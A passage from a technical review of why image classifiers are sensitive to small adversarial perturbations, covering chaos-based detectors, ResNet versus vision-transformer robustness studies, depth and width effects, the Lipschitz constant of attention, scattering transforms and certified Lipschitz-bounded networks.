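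Attacked digits had positive exponents more often than clean ones. In a test with one attack, a detector trained only on clean digits rejected all 100 attacked digits, but it also rejected 16.5% of the clean ones. On other attacks, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the attack and on whether the detector used two exponents or four. Both versions caught only 3% to 4% of the images from an attack that concentrates its changes on a few important pixels.

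The exponents measure how irregular the row of pixel values is. This calculation doesn't use the classifier, so it can't show that the classifier is chaotic. A clean digit has a uniform black background, and many attacks add faint noise to that background, which probably explains much of the effect. It would also explain why attacks that change only a few pixels mostly escape detection.

In *Approaching Adversarial Example Classification with Chaos Theory*, Pedraza, Deniz and Bueno (2020) tested the method with twelve attacks and found that it was not robust to ordinary image processing, such as adjusting the contrast or adding noise. They combined the exponents with the image's entropy, a measure of how varied its pixel values are, and detected attacks with 65% to 100% accuracy on MNIST.

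Kent objects that the theory behind such detectors isn't rigorous. A Lyapunov exponent compares an input with its neighbors, and an image produced by one attack isn't necessarily easier to attack again. The MNIST map by Storm and colleagues supports this, since the exponent falls again once an attack has carried a digit well past the boundary. A detector would then miss a strong attack even if it computed the network's exponent correctly.

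### The dispute over the word "chaotic"

Pedraza and colleagues assume that deep networks are chaotic and treat adversarial examples as the main sign of it, because a slight change in the input produces a totally different output. By that definition, networks with adversarial examples are chaotic, but so are the map from x to 1000x and a thermostat that switches on at exactly 20 degrees, because the definition omits everything that distinguishes chaos from steepness.

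*Analysis on the Nonlinear Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Li, 2018) argues more carefully that a classifier must behave chaotically near two very similar inputs if it has to separate them. For tanh networks, Li proves that the largest Lyapunov exponent can be made arbitrarily large by choosing the weights and input. Even a linear system can have a positive exponent just because its values grow without bound, so for ReLU networks Li analyzes the angle of the feature vector instead of its length. In two dimensions, with suitable weights, this angle can be arbitrarily sensitive to the input.

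These theorems show what networks can do with specially chosen weights. Li partly addresses this limitation with calculations showing that random tanh networks often have positive Lyapunov exponents, and infers that practical networks are chaotic too. But trained weights aren't random, and the task doesn't require chaos, because a single steep step can provide the local 40-fold stretch needed to separate two points that are 0.05 apart.

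Neither changing weights nor a finite record rules out chaos in a network. Researchers who study fluids apply finite-time exponents to currents that change constantly and that they observe only for a while. However, the fluid keeps moving after the measurements end, in the same space and under the same physical laws, so the finite-time exponent estimates a property of an ongoing process.

Liu and colleagues built classifiers that place a fixed chaotic system between two trainable linear layers, run it for a limited time and read off the result. In one version, the system was a random network that feeds its state back into itself. On MNIST, the classifier was most accurate when that network was in its chaotic range. It learned fastest when the network ran for roughly as many steps as a small difference needs to grow to the size of the whole range of states. This classifier can reasonably be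 said to contain chaos, because it contains a rule that would produce chaos if it kept running.

Nothing in an ordinary trained ResNet determines which layers would follow if the network were made deeper. One could extend ResNet-18 with endless residual blocks whose inner weights are all zero. These blocks pass on their input unchanged, so the features would stay the same and the Lyapunov exponent would fall to zero. One could also extend it with random tanh layers above the order-to-chaos threshold, and the exponent would settle at a positive value.

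Another obstacle to calling these networks chaotic is that the number of values changes between input and output. A chaotic system stretches differences and folds the states back into the same bounded region, where it can stretch them again. Kent's networks take a photo and output 101 class scores, which can't be fed back in as a photo, so a whole classifier can't repeat the process. Stretching and folding can still occur within its layers, as they do in the ten-layer tent network, but the folding needs separate evidence because a positive exponent doesn't reveal it.

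The term "chaos" has a firmer basis for random networks, since Poole and colleagues' "transient chaos" refers to a definite threshold in weight variance. Calling a trained network chaotic would suggest that its sensitivity grows exponentially with depth and occurs almost everywhere in input space. Sensitivity does not grow exponentially with depth in Kent's ResNets, and it is concentrated near class boundaries in the narrow networks of Storm and colleagues.

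Unlike an image classifier, a language model normally runs on its own output. It adds each new word to its input and runs again, and it can continue for thousands of steps with the same weights. Farid distinguishes three kinds of time in a language model: the layers, the steps of training, and the sequence of words it generates. An image classifier has only the first two. *Chaos in reason* tracked the internal states of language models as they generated text, and reports diverging trajectories and other signatures of deterministic chaos.

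## Whether other architectures are less sensitive

If the sensitivity comes from deep learning in general, replacing the convolutions should change little, because long weighted sums, products of many layers, and useful but fragile patterns in the data would all remain. If it comes from strided sampling and small shared filters, a network without them should be harder to attack, given the same data, size and training. Removing convolutions might also change only which perturbations work. Ortega Caro and colleagues found something like this. Their attacks on transformers nearly always succeeded but used lower frequencies than their attacks on convolutional networks.

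Vision transformers are an imperfect test of whether convolution causes the sensitivity, because they still cut the image into patches with a strided convolution and usually differ from ResNets in activation functions, normalization and training. Strong attacks also reduce the accuracy of almost any ordinarily trained network to about zero, which hides any differences between architectures, so a useful comparison requires very small perturbations or adversarially trained networks.

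### ResNet-50 against DeiT-S

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) reported in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* that vision transformers resisted adversarial perturbations better than convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that such comparisons were unfair. Some compared a ResNet-50 with 25 million weights to a transformer with 86 million. The training images, number of epochs and data augmentation (random alterations to the training images) could also differ.

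After 100 epochs of training on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million weights, had nearly the same accuracy on unaltered images, 76.9% and 76.8%. When AutoAttack could change each pixel value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of a gray level, DeiT-S classified 22.1% of images correctly and ResNet-50 17.8%. With a limit of 4 gray levels, both scored zero.

DeiT-S's small advantage at 0.001 can't be attributed to its lack of convolutions, because the two networks differed in other ways. DeiT-S was trained with strong augmentation and the AdamW optimizer, while ResNet-50 was trained with neither. DeiT-S also uses GELU as its activation function, where ResNet-50 uses ReLU. GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. It resembles ReLU but has no kink. Between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1, GELU's slope rises from 0.42 to 0.58, while ReLU's jumps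 from 0 to 1.

Bai and colleagues then trained both networks on adversarial examples. With ReLU, ResNet-50 was clearly less robust than DeiT-S, but replacing ReLU with GELU removed the gap. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet when each pixel value can change by up to 4 gray levels.

| Network | Activation | Unaltered images | 100-step gradient attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
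| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

Even here, the training wasn't identical. Adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with strong augmentation. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S the way people usually train convolutional networks, its accuracy under the 100-step attack fell to 31.9%, about the same as ResNet-50 with ReLU. With its own training method, DeiT-S at first reached only about 4% under a 5-step attack. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%.

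Each architecture therefore scored from about 32% to 40% under the same attack, depending on choices unrelated to convolution. With the best choices for each, the two differed by 0.05 percentage points. This is strong evidence that convolution does not have a large effect on robust accuracy, at least for networks of this size.

The benefit of GELU may not be general. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained more than 1,200 residual networks and found that whether smooth activation functions helped depended on the dataset and training settings. They kept ReLU in their own design.

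### Why other comparisons disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they test different kinds of change. Bai and colleagues also tried an attack that pastes four textured patches onto the image, covering at most 10% of it. DeiT-S classified 47.7% of these images correctly and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another. When ResNet-50 was trained with CutMix too, it reached 49.1%, and adding a second kind of augmentation raised this to 52.4%.

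*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2022) reports that vision transformers are more robust than ResNets when ordinary corruption damages a patch of the image, but more vulnerable when an attacker designs the patch. The attention mechanism can give a damaged patch little weight, but an attacker can also make it give a patch more weight.

Bai and colleagues found that DeiT-S handled larger natural changes, such as blur, fog or unusual photos, clearly better than ResNet-50, and they attributed the difference to DeiT-S's attention-based architecture. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) disputes this, reporting that redesigned convolutional networks can outperform transformers on such images.

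Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, likewise found "no clear winner" when they included ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows much of its design and training from transformers. In one test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photo, and either one was enough to determine the label. All 13 networks relied almost entirely on the digit. Replacing the photo with a random one left their accuracy at 96% to 100%, while replacing the digit reduced it to about 50%, the same as guessing.

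In another test, they replaced the backgrounds of photos. Accuracy was lower with a background from a different class than with one from the same class, by 2.9 to 3.6 percentage points for ConvNeXt, 4.0 to 4.5 for the transformers, and 4.5 to 7.0 for a family of large ResNets. The transformers therefore fell between the two convolutional families. These tests concern which parts of an image a network uses, so they provide little evidence about perturbations too small to see.

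Pinto and colleagues also disagree with Bai and colleagues about what a fair comparison is. DeiT normally trains for 300 epochs, so limiting it to 100 and removing some of its usual augmentation makes it perform worse than it could. Pinto and colleagues prefer to compare each architecture at its best. Such a comparison is more useful for someone choosing a network, but it can't show what the convolutions contribute.

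They also warn that networks with the same number of weights can still differ in other ways. Two large vision transformers, ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16, have about 307 and 305 million weights, but ViT-L/16 needs about four times as much computation because it cuts images into smaller patches.

### Recent work on transformers

More recent studies confirm that the features of transformers are also easy to change. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind Sabour and colleagues' attack to ViT-B, a 12-layer transformer. They altered 500 images so that the network's final features matched those of an unrelated image.

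In the first three layers, the features of the original and altered images pointed in nearly the same direction. They drifted apart in the middle layers and separated sharply in the last three, where the altered image's features approached the target's. The attack was designed to change the final features, which explains part of this pattern. Still, the result shows that a difference can stay small through the early layers and grow later in a network with no convolutions after its first step.

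Sensitivity also depends on the details of the attention mechanism. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) studied differential attention, which computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts λ times the second from the first to cancel attention to irrelevant parts of the input. But if the gradients of the two sets point in opposite directions, the subtraction makes the total gradient longer. With λ = 0.8 and two gradients of length 1, the total has length 0.2 if they point the same way and 1.8 if they point in opposite directions.

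In experiments by Takahashi and colleagues, attacks on this variant generally succeeded at least as often as attacks on standard attention. The gap was larger on small datasets than on ImageNet. Stacking more layers made the variant more robust to small perturbations but helped less against larger ones. They also state that transformers are more vulnerable than convolutional networks, but they cite earlier work for this and don't test it.

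Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, describe vision transformers as vulnerable in much the same way as convolutional networks. They analyze a simplified two-layer transformer. When the perturbations used in training are large enough, the attention weights hardly change from their starting values, so each patch keeps attending to all patches almost equally. The network then behaves like a linear model, although it can still become robust on the simple data the theory assumes.

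### Four adversarially trained ImageNet networks

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) give figures for four larger networks, all adversarially trained on ImageNet with changes of up to 4 gray levels. Swin-L is a transformer that applies attention within small windows and shifts them between layers. The accuracies for every network come from the same 1,000 images.

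| Network | Type | Weights | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, 4 gray levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Reznik and colleagues warn that the training methods differed. ResNet-101 was trained on a shorter schedule with a different optimizer, while the other three trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and stronger augmentation. ViT-B/16 also has almost twice as many weights as ResNet-101, so its lead of 7.5 points has several possible causes.

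ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are much better matched in size and training. Swin-L leads by 2.2 points, or 22 images out of 1,000, and chance could explain much of that gap. The two convolutional networks differ by 17.9 points. Any advantage from removing convolutions is small compared with the combined effect of size, design and training.

### Depth and width

Researchers also disagree about whether deeper or wider networks are more sensitive. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, proved an upper bound on the expected Lipschitz constant of a network with random weights. In a fully connected network, each layer contributes a factor of

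(√h₁ + √h₂)σ,

where h₁ and h₂ are the numbers of units before and after the layer's weights, and σ is the weights' standard deviation. The bound therefore grows exponentially with depth whenever the typical factor is above 1. It also grows with width, but only if σ stays the same. With 100 units per layer and σ = 0.1, the factor is 2. With 400 units it is 4, but reducing σ to 0.05 brings it back to 2. The usual ways of choosing starting weights make this kind of adjustment, so the theorem alone is weak evidence that wide networks are more sensitive.

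Their experiments are more informative. They adversarially trained 125 versions of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, each with a different combination of block counts in its three stages. Some networks with 20 million weights were more robust than others with over 80 million. The standard design, with five blocks in each stage, ranked 45th. The five most robust networks had only one or three blocks in the last stage, and most had many blocks in the earlier stages.

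Narrowing the last stage also helped. Reducing its width factor from 10 to 4 raised accuracy on attacked images to 55.0%, from about 52% for the standard design. But removing the last stage entirely made the network less robust than the standard design. Extra layers can therefore help or harm robustness, depending on where they are.

Huang, Lu and colleagues studied the same question while holding the amount of computation fixed. They found that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones, and that a depth-to-width ratio of 7 to 3 gave the best results.

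Kent found the opposite effect of depth in plain convolutional networks with ordinary training, where the susceptibility ratio rose with depth up to 32 layers but hardly depended on width. Kent notes that this conflicts with both Huang studies.

However, Kent's ratio measures how far the class scores move, while the Huang studies measure how many attacked images the network still classifies correctly. Kent also added layers without reducing the width, so the deeper networks used more computation. Kent's networks had no adversarial training. Extra depth may help a network learn to classify attacked images even if it makes an ordinarily trained network more sensitive.

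Kent's ResNet results suggest that residual connections also matter, since the ratio barely changed between 18 and 152 layers. Neither group's results support a general rule that deeper networks are more sensitive.

### Attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Attention is theoretically worse than convolution in one respect. A network of convolutions and ReLUs always has a finite Lipschitz constant, because the constant can't exceed the product of the most that each layer can stretch a change in its input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

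An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. If the tokens are single numbers, the weight that token i gives to token j is proportional to

exp(a·xᵢ·xⱼ),

where a is a learned number. When xᵢ is zero, all the weights are equal and the output is the plain average. The derivative of that output with respect to xᵢ is then

1/N + a × (variance of the N tokens).

Suppose that a = 1 and the tokens are 0, 10 and −10. Their variance is about 66.7, so the derivative for the first token is 67. Raising that token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to 0.67. If the other tokens are 100 and −100, the same change moves the output to about 57.5, because the first token now gives much more weight to 100 than to −100. The derivative grows as the other tokens get larger, so no finite constant bounds it for all inputs.

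Pixel values have a limited range, though, and Kim and colleagues point out that attention does have a Lipschitz constant when its inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) therefore considers the restriction to bounded inputs minor in practice. The constant can still be large, as in the example with tokens no larger than 10. According to Luo and colleagues, the known bounds on it grow with both the size of the inputs and the number of tokens.

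Kim and colleagues also designed a form of attention with a finite constant for inputs of any size. Its weights depend on the distance between tokens instead of their product. In the example above, the first token is far from the other two, so it gives nearly all its weight to itself, and a small change no longer shifts attention to a distant token. The layer must also use the same learned weights for both tokens in each comparison. The bound on the constant still grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens.

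The lack of a global Lipschitz constant doesn't make trained transformers more fragile than convolutional networks. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, DeiT-S was as robust as the best ResNet-50, even though only the ResNet has a finite constant on unbounded inputs. A worst case that requires extreme inputs is a poor guide to how a network handles ordinary photos, and so is AlexNet's bound of 792,792.

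### Stable convolutional features

Convolution doesn't force a network to be sensitive. The scattering transform, developed by Stéphane Mallat and Joan Bruna, is a convolutional feature extractor that can't enlarge any difference between two images.

Its filters are untrained wavelets, which are short wave patterns of different sizes and orientations. The transform convolves the image with each wavelet, takes the absolute value of the result and averages it over a window. Averaging removes detail. To recover some of it, the transform also applies the wavelets to the absolute values before they are averaged, and it can repeat this for several layers.

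Two properties keep differences from growing. First, the wavelets and the averaging filter divide up the spatial frequencies, and their scale ensures that the squared responses at each frequency add up to no more than the original. Together, the filters therefore can't lengthen a difference. Second, taking absolute values never moves two numbers further apart. The features S(x) and S(y) of any two images then satisfy

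‖S(x) − S(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖,

however many layers there are.

In a version with two pixels a and b, the features are (a + b)/√2 and |a − b|/√2. Without the absolute value, this would be a rotation and reflection, which preserves every distance. The images (0.31, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.31) are about 0.014 apart, but their features are identical because the absolute value discards which pixel is brighter. For many other pairs of images the distance stays the same, and it never increases.

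The transform is also stable when an image shifts or bends slightly. For a pure shift, the change in the features is at most proportional to the shift divided by the width of the averaging window, a ratio of 1/32 for a one-pixel shift and a 32-pixel window. Other deformations add terms to the bound that depend on how much the shift varies across the image. In ordinary strided networks, by contrast, a one-pixel shift can alter the features a great deal.

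Stable features don't guarantee a stable classifier, because the final layer can have large weights. Fixed wavelets also can't adapt to the data, so a classifier can make finer distinctions only from what the transform preserves.

### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

A network can also have trained filters and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The simplest method is to limit the constant of every layer. According to Kim and colleagues, earlier researchers did this in convolutional networks by rescaling the weights. They first estimated each layer's largest singular value by repeatedly applying the layer's matrix to a vector, which gradually turns the vector towards the direction of greatest stretch. If the estimate was above a limit c, they multiplied the layer's weights by c divided by the estimate.

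With c = 1, no convolution can enlarge a difference. ReLU can't either, so a plain stack of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A residual connection, x + f(x), can still double a difference even if f never enlarges one. Averaging x and f(x) instead of adding them prevents this.

A residual network can be sensitive to small input changes even if the Lipschitz constant of the layers inside each block is limited. If f has a Lipschitz constant of 0.9, the block x + f(x) is invertible, so two different images never have exactly the same features. But each block can stretch a difference by a factor of up to 1.9, and ten blocks by a factor of up to 613.

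A network that shrinks differences too much can't separate the classes. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, reviews components that address this problem. Orthogonal convolutions preserve the length of a difference instead of only limiting it. Sorting activations keep every number and only reorder them within small groups, so (3, −1) becomes (−1, 3). ReLU would turn the same pair into (3, 0), losing the −1.

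A Lipschitz constant of 1 gives every image a guarantee. If the features are the class scores, a perturbation of length r can change the difference between two scores by at most √2·r. When the highest score leads the next by m, no perturbation shorter than

m/√2

can change the label. For a lead of 0.5, this radius is about 0.35. Unlike accuracy under an attack, the guarantee doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is.

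Shrinking an existing network's weights isn't enough alone to give a useful guarantee. Dividing AlexNet's scores by 792,792 would bring its bound down to 1, but the lead of the highest score would shrink by the same factor, so the guaranteed radius would stay as tiny as before. The network has to learn large leads while the limit is in force.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and whose classification is guaranteed to stay the same under any change up to a stated radius. It can't exceed the accuracy on unaltered images or the robust accuracy within the same radius. An image doesn't count if the correct class's score leads the next highest by too little for the guarantee, even if no attack within the radius would succeed.

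The required lead also grows with image size. To guarantee a label against any change of up to 8 gray levels per value, this method needs a lead of about 2.5 for a CIFAR-10 photo and about 17 for a color photo of 224×224 pixels. The network can't create these leads by amplifying small differences between images.

A strict guarantee also has to cover the normalization layers. Sedghi and colleagues limited how much the convolutions in a ResNet could enlarge differences, but they did not limit the normalization layers.

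Shrinking a network can also make it less sensitive, though less accurate. When Huang, Wang and colleagues cut their redesigned network from 17 million weights to about 1 million, its scores moved less under attack and its predictions became more stable. But its accuracy fell from 87.0% to 80.6% on unaltered images and from 55.0% to 50.9% under attack.
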